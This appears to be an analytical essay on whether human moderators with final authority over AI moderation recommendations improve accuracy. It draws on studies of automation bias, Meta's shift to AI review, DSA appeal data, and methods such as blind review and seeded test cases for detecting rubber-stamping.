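Time targets can force moderators to approve recommendations they haven't examined. Suppose a moderator has to decide 600 cases in eight hours, or one every 48 seconds. If a proper examination takes 60 seconds on average and an unread approval takes 5, the moderator can examine at most 469 cases and must approve the other 131 unread, even if they completely distrust the AI.

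Research in other fields suggests that time pressure also affects the cases people do examine. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks seemed to increase reliance on automated advice, and Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people anchored more strongly when they had less time. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the low-prevalence effect between tasks with and without time limits.

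Quality scores that count overrides as mistakes can also encourage moderators to agree with the AI. In the earlier example, moderator A caught most of the AI's errors, while moderator C approved every recommendation. If a platform scored moderators by how often they matched the AI, A would get 95% and C would get 100%. A would miss a 98% target and C would meet it, even though A got 98% of final decisions right and C got only 95% right.

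A platform could end up with such a score without intending to. If the people who audit moderators' decisions also see the AI recommendation, they may anchor on it and mark justified overrides as mistakes. No published experiment seems to have tested how scores like this affect moderators, so this explanation is based on reasoning about incentives.

Evidence on other incentives is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it had no consistent effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the participants may already have been doing their best. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they are accountable to others.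 The effect presumably depends on whether they have to answer for being wrong or for disagreeing with the AI.

### People who did catch errors

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, resisted wrong advice from software better than one might expect. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. The county gave them the software in August 2016. It showed a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases and marked some of the highest-risk ones as mandatory investigations, which staff could turn down only with a supervisor's approval.

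The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores and see what staff had done when the software was wrong. Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They also noticed many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

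These staff were not rubber-stamping, since they rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels despite the extra step. But they also rejected 34% of mandatory labels overall, so they were only somewhat more likely to reject a mistaken one. These figures are not a true catch rate and false override rate, because callers sometimes gave staff information that the score did not include, so a correctly calculated score could still be the wrong answer.

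De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff could still look up the original records, including information the software had miscounted, and had time to do so. They had also learned the job before the software arrived. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and note that newer staff might do worse. A moderator who has always worked with AI recommendations, and who sees a post without the conversation around it, lacks both that earlier experience and that access to information.

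In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used AI to review default judgments, which are court rulings against a party that did not respond. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from following its good advice than they lost from following its bad advice. People can also rely on AI too little, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Participants did this in a fact-checking experiment discussed in the next section.

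### How much of the evidence comes from moderators

Very little of this research involved working moderators, and Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that few such studies have been published. Theirs is one of them, but it measured how explanations affect moderators' speed.

The best field evidence comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers do most of the moderation. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied 23 language editions that used software to flag possibly damaging edits. The software flags an edit when its score passes a set threshold, so edits just above and just below it should be similar except for the flag. Volunteers reversed the flagged edits more often, and the flag had a larger effect on edits by established editors.

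When a flagged edit was reversed, other users were less likely to undo the reversal. This suggests that the flagged edits had real problems, unless the flags influenced those users too. A flag also differs from a recommendation to remove something, and it may have had more effect on which edits the volunteers looked at than on how they judged them.

| Source | Who took part | What it can show about moderators |
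|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Crowd workers | Suggestions shift judgments on subjective questions |
| Beck and colleagues | Crowd workers | Extra work discourages corrections, on a factual task |
| Li and colleagues | Members of the public | Good advice can reduce some biases and increase others |
| Evans and colleagues | Radiologists | Experts miss rare targets |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff at work | Experienced staff can resist some wrong scores |
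| TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Wikipedia volunteers at work | Flags change what volunteers reverse |
| Calabrese and colleagues | Professional moderators | Some explanations speed up decisions |

Crowd workers may be easier to influence than professionals. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on those questions. Expertise helped, but not nearly enough to remove the problem. Professional moderators may do better than crowd workers because of their expertise, or worse because they face quotas and long shifts.

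### Remedies that act on the causes

One way to reduce anchoring is to have moderators record a provisional decision on a post before they see the AI's recommendation, then let them revise it. Schroeder and colleagues show how much independent judgments can differ, but they did not test whether judging first makes people more accurate. Bengio and colleagues offer more general support, reporting that getting people to think slowly and deliberately can counteract anchoring. No one seems to have tested this with working moderators.

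If moderators had to judge each post before seeing the AI's recommendation, they would have to read every post and would lose any time saved by approving obvious cases quickly. A platform might therefore use this method only for bans or for a random share of cases. Moderators can also guess the recommendation without seeing it if the queue contains only posts the AI flagged. Mixing in posts it didn't flag would make guessing harder.

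Another proposal is to make agreement as much work as disagreement. Beck and colleagues tested one version of this, in which some participants could reject a figure as easily as accept it. These participants caught more errors than those who had to enter a correction, but they also rejected more correct figures and were no more accurate overall. The trade-off would be worse where errors are rare. If easier overrides raised both the catch rate and the false override rate by two percentage points, a moderator handling 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, would correct one more error and create 19 new ones.

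A platform could instead make approval harder, for example by asking moderators to give a short reason for every decision. This might lead them to examine posts more closely without making careless overrides easier, but Beck and colleagues did not test it. Under a tight time target, moderators might paste in the same reason each time.

Smaller changes to the screen may also help. Schroeder's results are a reason not to highlight the recommended action in advance, and they suggest that just labeling a suggestion as AI-generated does little. The effect of explanations depends on their form. Moderators in the study by Calabrese and colleagues often ignored generic explanations but decided 7.4% faster with structured ones, though faster decisions are not necessarily better.

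The content of an explanation may matter too. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, reasons against one party significantly shifted people's judgments, while reasons in favor of the other party did not. A platform could try showing moderators the best argument against the AI recommendation, but it would need to check that this didn't simply lead them to overrule the AI more often when it was right.

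The low-prevalence effect is the hardest of these causes to counter, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as particularly stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a set of experiments that tested several remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but these also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to breast screening did not improve detection over having two people screen each case, so test cases in a moderation queue may be better for measuring moderators' catch rate than for raising it.

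## Does a human final decision make AI moderation safer?

A moderator who resists every pressure to agree with the AI doesn't necessarily make better decisions than the AI would alone. The usual argument for giving a person final authority rests on five claims:

1. The moderator can recognize the AI's errors.
2. The moderator has the time and information to do so.
3. The moderator is free to act on what they find.
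4. The moderator corrects more errors than they introduce.
5. A named person's decision makes someone accountable for the outcome.

Skill, time and freedom improve accuracy only if they lead a moderator to correct more errors than the moderator introduces. Accountability could justify keeping a human moderator even if accuracy stayed the same.

### Can people recognize the AI's errors?

The most detailed recent test is a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026). In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that it was true and a link to a Google search, and they learned the right answer after giving their own. They earned 35 cents per correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their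 accuracy.

The researchers had calibrated the AI's estimates, so about 70% of the statements it gave a 70% chance of being true were true. These estimates are enough to calculate how accurate the AI would have been alone. If it puts the chance that a statement is true at *x*, choosing the more likely answer is correct with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

When the AI's estimate was 50%, it would have been right half the time, while participants were right 62% of the time. They clearly knew or found out things the AI had missed. But when the estimate was above 69% or below 33%, participants did worse than if they had followed it. These effects roughly canceled out, so participants got 73.5% of answers right, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

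Participants gave the AI's estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' slight distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

People can spot some of an AI's errors, but they have trouble telling the AI's errors from their own. Professional moderators may do better, but expertise doesn't guarantee that they will use the AI well. An earlier study discussed by Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists underused AI predictions, but because they distrusted the AI, not because they were overconfident. If moderators resemble radiologists, showing them the AI's track record might help more than warning them about their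 own mistakes.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that people defer to AI, such as the annotators' shift toward GPT-4's labels, but the tasks were very different. The fact-checkers had a right answer to find, a financial incentive to find it and immediate feedback, while moderators often judge ambiguous posts and seldom learn whether they were right. A moderator could also defer too much on some posts and too little on others.

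In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of automation erodes the abilities people need to supervise it. Their position paper is about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, and draws on research from other fields. If the same is true of moderation, a moderator who mostly approves recommendations will gradually get worse at judging posts unaided, and a catch rate measured in their first month will overstate their later performance.

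### Do they have the time and information?

Quotas and missing context often prevent reviewers from examining a case properly, but removing those obstacles may not be enough. Participants in the fact-checking experiment could look things up, yet they reported using outside sources for only 64% of statements. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it 100% likely to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely.

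This was partly sensible, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated that seeing the AI's predictions barely reduced the quality of participants' own judgments on average. The loss was largest for statements to which the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true, where participants' own judgments became 2.7 percentage points less likely to be correct. In moderation, a similar loss would matter most to users whose posts the AI had confidently misjudged, because a confident recommendation gives the moderator no reason to suspect a mistake.

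Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to what they are approving after enough requests for permission. Moderators working through a queue also face one approval request after another, although each case is usually much simpler than an agent's plan.

Sometimes the AI has better information than the moderator. Meta (2026) describes a case in which someone accessed an account from a new location, then changed the password and edited the profile. Each change could look harmless to a human reviewer, but Meta's AI identified the combination as a takeover. A moderator who can't see how such signals fit together has little basis for overriding the AI.

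The moderator's advantage is that they can ask the user what happened. In the case of the medical photos, asking might have revealed the nurse's request. Few queues allow time for this, so a platform that relies on it has to build that time into the process.

### Are they free to disagree?

Final authority has little effect if moderators lose pay or status for using it. But moderators who can overrule the AI without penalty can also do so when it is right. Participants in the fact-checking experiment were penalized only for wrong answers, not for disagreeing with the AI, and they still disagreed too often.

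The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows that a human override can do serious damage. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how operators thought too much water was flowing through the system and shut off backup pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. The operators could override the safety system, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they used instead was misleading.

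Moderators need final authority to correct the AI's mistakes. But making overrides easier will probably help only if moderators can also see what they need to judge the case, such as the conversation around a post.

### Do they correct more errors than they introduce?

As the comparison of moderators A, B and C showed, review reduces the number of errors only if the moderator removes more than they add. The break-even condition is:

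AI error rate × catch rate > AI accuracy × false override rate

Dividing both sides by the AI's accuracy gives the highest false override rate a moderator can have before review stops helping:

| AI error rate | Limit if the moderator catches 40% of errors | Limit if the moderator catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 34% |
| 13.6% | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

A platform should therefore get more from its moderators by giving them the cases where the AI is unsure.

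#### The best division of work

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in September 2024 with about 2,000 new participants, who each judged statements under five arrangements:

| Who decides | What people see of the AI's estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | Not applicable | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The full estimate | 72.3% |
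| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Nothing | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | The full estimate | 74.9% |

The best arrangement let the AI decide when its estimate was above 69% or below 33% and left the uncertain cases to people. It was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

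When people had to decide every case, the AI's estimates raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. If a rule requires a person to make every decision, then withholding the estimates could do more harm than good. Even with the estimates, people were slightly less accurate on average than the AI alone, so rubber-stamping every prediction would have raised their average accuracy.

More elaborate ways of combining each participant's answer with the AI's estimate would not have improved accuracy much. The researchers calculated that an ideal statistical combination would have been right 75.3% of the time.

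#### What changes with a better AI

GPT-4o had no internet access in the experiment, and newer models are much more accurate, so the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model with web search. It was right 86.4% of the time on its own. If people made every decision after seeing its estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of cases between people and the model would reach 86.7% accuracy. People would decide 13.9% of cases under that division, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o.

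A drop in accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0% means that people would introduce 34 more errors than they corrected in every 1,000 cases. If they caught 40% of the AI's errors, for example, they would also be overriding about 10% of its correct answers, well above the 6.3% limit in the table.

This estimate assumes that people would respond to a given level of AI confidence as they did in 2024. They might trust a better model more, which would narrow the gap. The researchers also checked 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the answer key, and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The model therefore probably makes fewer real mistakes than its score suggests, which would leave people even fewer errors to correct.

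Moderators could still be more useful than these fact-checkers, particularly on posts whose meaning depends on a community's habits. They could also take more time. A team that now has 48 seconds for each case could spend almost six minutes on each if it reviewed only 13.9% of them. But as in the earlier low-confidence example, no one would review the posts that the AI had confidently misjudged unless their authors appealed.

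#### Safer for whom?

Counting all errors together hides the benefit of review to people whose posts would have been wrongly removed. Suppose moderators see only recommendations to remove posts, and 50 of 1,000 are wrong. They keep up 25 of the 50 harmless posts, but also 40 posts that break the rules. Total errors rise from 50 to 65, so the review fails the break-even test, even though wrongful removals fall by half.

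When moderators review only removals, they can't cause a wrongful removal, because every override leaves a post up. This protects people who post, but it can leave up posts that hurt others. A platform should decide which errors it cares about most before claiming that human review makes users safer.

### Meta's move from human to AI review

Meta is testing the opposite view, that AI should take over much of the review that people used to do. In March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors as it deployed more advanced AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among those contractors. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, large language models have since taken over half of all requests for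 human review, and Meta plans for AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

Meta says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. In an earlier test, Meta found that AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and deploys it only if it consistently outperforms current methods.

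Employees gave the Guardian a very different account in November 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they said the AI often removes posts it should leave up and struggles with nuance, especially in languages other than English. They described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee repeatedly tried to reach teams about a problem before learning that they no longer existed. Staff also said that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. heise online also reports internal criticism that Meta is moving too fast and lacks adequate ways to measure performance, which Meta disputes.

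Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 on posts in widely used languages and 10 on posts in other languages. If AI cut the 90 to 72 and raised the 10 to 15, there would be 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more for users of the less common languages. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, written for a network of digital rights groups, warns that weaker safety teams will hurt users in the Global South most, because online abuse there has turned into offline persecution before.

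Meta's figures also don't show how it counts mistakes. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and AI correctly removes 10% more posts than they do. If the number of mistakes falls by 13%, AI wrongly removes 87 posts. If the share of removals that are mistaken falls by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, it wrongly removes about 94.

The staff accounts have weaknesses too. They include no error rates, employees are more likely to hear about failures than routine successes, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. The accounts are stronger evidence that some teams can no longer fix mistakes than that the AI makes more mistakes.

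Neither side's evidence settles whether a person should make the final decision on AI recommendations, because Meta compared AI with human reviewers, not with reviewers using AI. But if Meta's figures are right, people have fewer errors left to correct. Meta will still need some human judgments to tell whether its AI is getting worse. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, and a much smaller team will produce fewer of these.

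### Does a named person make the decision accountable?

When a person makes the final decision, there is someone to ask for reasons and to hold responsible for a mistake. But that person may be blamed for a process they barely control. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

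One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot could no longer work as designed, and the pilots responded wrongly. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was beginning to replace the sensors. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of an aircraft, even though the autopilot controls most of a typical flight.

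A moderator with final authority may be blamed for the AI's mistakes. If they approve 600 recommendations in a shift and one wrongly bans a small business, the platform can truthfully say that a person made the decision. It may then discipline the moderator without changing the quota, the review screen or the AI. On a small forum, the blame may be more personal, because members know which volunteer banned their friend but may not know that software recommended the ban.

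Elish chose a few well-known accidents to explain the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public blamed the software and its manufacturer, not the technicians. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of investigation had established the cause by the time the accidents became public. People are perhaps most likely to blame a moderator when a decision causes an outcry before anyone has looked at what the AI recommended.

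Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues more broadly against relying on a person as the safeguard. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require, such as reliably catching an algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails.

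This could be a reason to improve human oversight rather than give it up. Green partly agrees, since he doesn't want governments to leave decisions to algorithms alone or to ban algorithms. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable.

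Green notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government. A platform could follow the same principle by publishing its moderators' catch rate and false override rate before presenting human review as a safeguard. Responsibility would then rest with the managers who chose the AI, the quota and the staffing. They have far more control over the error rate than any one moderator.

### Reasons to keep a person even without a gain in accuracy

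People may accept a decision more readily if another person made it. Green cites research in which people considered decisions by algorithms less fair and trustworthy than decisions by humans, and found it dehumanizing to be evaluated by an algorithm. He also describes the case for discretion, which is that a person can respond to circumstances no one foresaw when writing the rule. But discretion can also let in bias and lead to different decisions in similar cases, and it gives a decision legitimacy only if someone actually exercised it.

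Human judgment matters most when there is no single right way to apply a rule. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician, speaking in parliament during a political crisis, called for the hanging of public officials, including himself. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, and Meta's software flagged it 45 times as possible incitement. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it violated the rules. Meta's specialists decided to leave the video up, and the Oversight Board agreed in 2024.

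An AI could have reached the same result, but someone had to decide how much violent rhetoric the public should be able to hear from its politicians. Error rates and catch rates can't settle that question, because calculating them requires a known right answer. On a small forum, the volunteers who wrote a rule may have a better claim than any model to decide what it should cover, even when they want to depart from their own past decisions.

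Reviewing appeals is another good use of a person's time. An appeal can add facts that neither the AI nor the first moderator had, and it lets users challenge mistakes the AI made with high confidence. Meta says people will continue to play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who lose an account by mistake often have no way to appeal except to more AI. When software makes most of the initial decisions, a platform depends heavily on appeals to catch the software's mistakes, so users need to be able to reach a person who can look at the case afresh.

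## How to detect rubber-stamping early

Platforms already keep some records that could reveal rubber-stamping, such as how often a moderator agrees with the AI and how long each decision takes. These records are easy to check, but a careful moderator can produce the same patterns as a careless one. Better evidence comes from cases where someone knows, or later establishes, that the AI recommendation was wrong.

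### Patterns in ordinary records

The agreement rate is the weakest signal because it depends on the AI as much as on the moderator. Suppose moderator A from the earlier example, who agreed with the AI in 95% of cases, now agrees in 98%. The AI's error rate may have fallen from 5% to 1% while A works as before, or the AI may be unchanged while A's catch rate has dropped from 80% to 17%.

To distinguish rubber-stamping from justified agreement, a platform needs a separate estimate of how often the AI is wrong. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) recommends comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with known errors is not reviewing. That standard is too strict for a few dozen cases but reasonable for several thousand, unless errors are extremely rare. A moderator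 who knows that the platform tracks override rates can meet the standard by overriding a few recommendations at random.

Time per decision is a little more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people take longer over complex cases. At 240 words a minute, a 120-word post takes 30 seconds to read, so a moderator who approves a recommendation after 4 seconds has not read the whole post, though they may have recognized a spam message they had seen fifty times that day. A normal review time isn't strong evidence of careful review either. The annotators who moved toward GPT-4's labels took longer than those who worked alone, and a moderator can leave a case open while doing something else.

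A moderator who spends 9 seconds on both 20-word and 300-word posts is probably not reading the longer ones in full. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether reviewers seek more information when the stakes rise. For example, a platform could check whether a moderator opens an account's history before approving a ban, although moderators who know about the check can open the history without reading it.

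A long run of approvals is easier to interpret because its probability can be calculated. In the earlier example, 5% of recommendations are wrong and the moderator catches 80% of those errors. If cases are independent and the moderator never overrides a correct recommendation, the chance of 100 approvals in a row is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%. For a moderator who catches only 40% of errors, it is about 13%.

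The 1.7% applies to a set of 100 cases chosen in advance. A supervisor who searches a moderator's whole history for a run of 100 cases without an override will soon find one. The good moderator in this example would complete such a run about once every 1,460 cases, or every two and a half shifts at 600 cases a shift. To limit false alarms to one in 100 shifts, the supervisor would have to set the alarm at a run of about 190. Even then, a good moderator could have a long run during a wave of obvious spam, because the AI's errors are not spread evenly. A rubber-stamper can also reset the count with a single random override.

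Identical or missing reasons suggest that a moderator did not consider each post separately. But identical spam posts should get identical reasons, and some review screens may offer only a fixed menu of reasons. Asking for free text may not help, because a moderator can have a chatbot write a new reason for every approval.

To test whether the reasons fit the posts, a colleague could be given ten posts and their ten reasons in scrambled order and asked to match them. Guessing would match one pair correctly on average. If the colleague did little better, the reasons would contain almost nothing specific to the posts. This idea is untested, and it would fail if all ten posts broke the same rule in the same way.

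Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Moderators can manipulate all four patterns without examining any posts, so a platform should use the patterns to decide where to look more closely, not to score individual moderators.

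### Reversals on appeal

Appeals give stronger evidence because someone is supposed to look at the case again. Users won 30% of appeals under the DSA, but they choose which decisions to contest, so the error rate across all decisions could be much lower.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. If users appeal 40% of the wrong removals and 5% of the correct ones, the platform receives about 68 appeals, of which 20 are justified. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 30% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong. If a simpler appeal form then raised the appeal rates to 60% and 20%, the reversal rate would fall to 14% without any change in how moderators worked.

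Users can also take a case to an out-of-court dispute body. The 52% reversal rate given earlier for these bodies covers disputes from the first half of 2025, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years*. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Euronews (2026). The centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. In its first report, for November 2024 to August 2025, it had overturned more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*.

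Many of these reversals do not mean that anyone found a mistake. Dawn reports that in the first period, Appeals Centre Europe often ruled for the user when the platform gave no details about the removed post or suspended account. YouTube supplied no content, so the body could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. RTÉ also reports many default decisions in users' favor. Appeals Centre Europe says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs for an independent review. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues identify similar limits on information-sharing in 2025 data from several dispute bodies.

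Default decisions probably affect the 70% figure less, because the body can read a post that is still up. But that figure covers only posts that someone reported and then cared enough to pursue.

A low reversal rate can be just as misleading, because the people who handle appeals may rubber-stamp too. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a parliamentary question to the European Commission, cites tests by HateAid, a group that supports victims of online abuse. The share of internal complaints that succeeded against a platform's refusal to act fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. It seems unlikely that better first decisions had left fewer justified complaints, because platforms removed only 57% of the illegal content that HateAid reported, even after it had exhausted every remedy.

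The published totals also combine decisions by software with decisions by people, so they can't show how often moderators rubber-stamp. A platform can learn more from its own records by linking each reversal to the moderator who made the original decision. If it assigns cases at random, each moderator should get a similar share of users who are likely to appeal. Suppose moderators A and C each review 1,000 posts that the AI recommends removing, 50 of them wrongly. A approves 10 of the wrongful removals, and C, who approves everything, approves all 50. If 40% of the affected users appealed successfully, A would have 4 reversals and C would have 20.

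The main drawback of using appeals to detect rubber-stamping is delay. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content that a platform removed up to six months earlier, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A moderator can also lower their appeal count by leaving doubtful posts up, since the people who posted them then have nothing to appeal. The platform can lower every moderator's count by making the appeal form hard to find.

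### Blind review of a random sample

In a blind review, a person decides a case without seeing the AI recommendation or an earlier moderator's decision. If the platform picks cases at random, the review covers posts whose authors would never have appealed, as well as harmful posts that a moderator left up. Moderators can't easily manipulate the results, because they don't know which cases a colleague will see. A manager could still distort the results by leaving difficult queues out of the sample.

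Blind review is a slow check because few of the reviewed cases contain an error. If 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, a colleague who reviews 10 cases a day will see about one wrong recommendation every two days and need about 40 days to see 20. At a minute per case, checking one moderator takes 6 hours and 40 minutes of work.

The colleague's own mistakes can also make the original moderator's catch rate look much lower than it is. For example, the colleague might review 400 cases, including 20 wrong recommendations, and recognize 16 of the 20 but mistakenly disagree with 3% of the 380 correct recommendations, or about 11. The platform would then count 27 apparent errors, 11 of which were correct recommendations. If the original moderator caught 80% of the real errors, independently of the colleague, they would have overridden only about 13 of the 27, and their catch rate would appear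 to be 47%. A third person should therefore settle each disagreement, also without knowing who decided what.

Sampling from cases where the AI was unsure saves time. In the earlier example, where 200 low-confidence cases contained 40 errors, a reviewer checking 10 of these a day would see about 20 errors in 10 days. But this sample would measure only how well moderators handle recommendations they already had reason to doubt.

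A platform can also run a blind review without a second person by hiding the AI recommendation from the original moderator in a random share of cases. If the moderator's decision differs from the hidden recommendation in 10% of those cases, but they override only 1% of the recommendations they can see, the recommendations are influencing them. The gap between the two rates shows how much of their agreement depends on seeing the AI's answer first. That influence isn't necessarily harmful, because the AI may be correcting the moderator's mistakes.

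### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer that the platform mixes in with real cases without telling the moderator which it is. To measure the catch rate, the platform attaches a wrong recommendation to the test post. It records the moderator's decision but doesn't apply it, so a missed error harms no user. Mitchell and colleagues call such tests canaries, and suggest that a moderator who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

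Suppose a platform gives a moderator 20 seeded errors and raises an alarm if they catch 12 or fewer. If each case is independent, the number caught follows a binomial distribution. The table also shows what would happen with 40 seeded errors and an alarm at 26 or fewer:

| True catch rate | Chance of an alarm with 20 errors | Chance of an alarm with 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
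| 70% | 23% | 30% |
| 60% | 58% | 79% |
| 50% | 87% | 98% |

With 20 seeded errors, the test will probably detect a fall in a moderator's catch rate from 80% to 50%, but it will usually miss a fall to 70%. A moderator who takes the test every month and whose catch rate stays at 80% has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The platform should respond to an alarm by giving a second set of 20. A moderator with a catch rate of 80% would fail both sets 0.1% of the time, while one whose rate had fallen to 50% would fail both 75% of the time.

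At four seeded errors a day, the first set takes a working week and about 20 minutes of the moderator's time. Blind review takes 40 days to include as many natural errors, but it is still necessary because only a check of real cases shows how often the AI is wrong. It can also reveal kinds of mistakes that no one thought to test for.

*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors but also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If a moderator had these rates in a queue where 5% of recommendations were wrong, they would correct 22 errors per 1,000 cases and introduce 95 new ones. A platform that seeded only wrong recommendations would miss the new errors, so it should also seed correct ones to measure the false override rate.

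### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports have long used a form of seeding called threat image projection (TIP). The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it had projected one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the projected item. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes a message that also tells screeners when they have missed a projected item.

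The system calculates each screener's hit rate, the share of projected items that the screener detects. This corresponds to a moderator's catch rate on seeded errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, at many airports, EU rules require screeners below a minimum hit rate to take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work.

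In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether these scores should be given so much weight. They analyzed about 1.2 million projected items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

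Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those whose hit rate on projected items was one standard deviation higher had roughly 1.5 times the odds of finding it. But screeners detected a larger share of projected items than of real ones, so someone with a 90% hit rate would probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. Moderators, too, are likely to catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones. A platform can use seeded cases to compare one month with another, but shouldn't present the result as the share of real errors its moderators catch.

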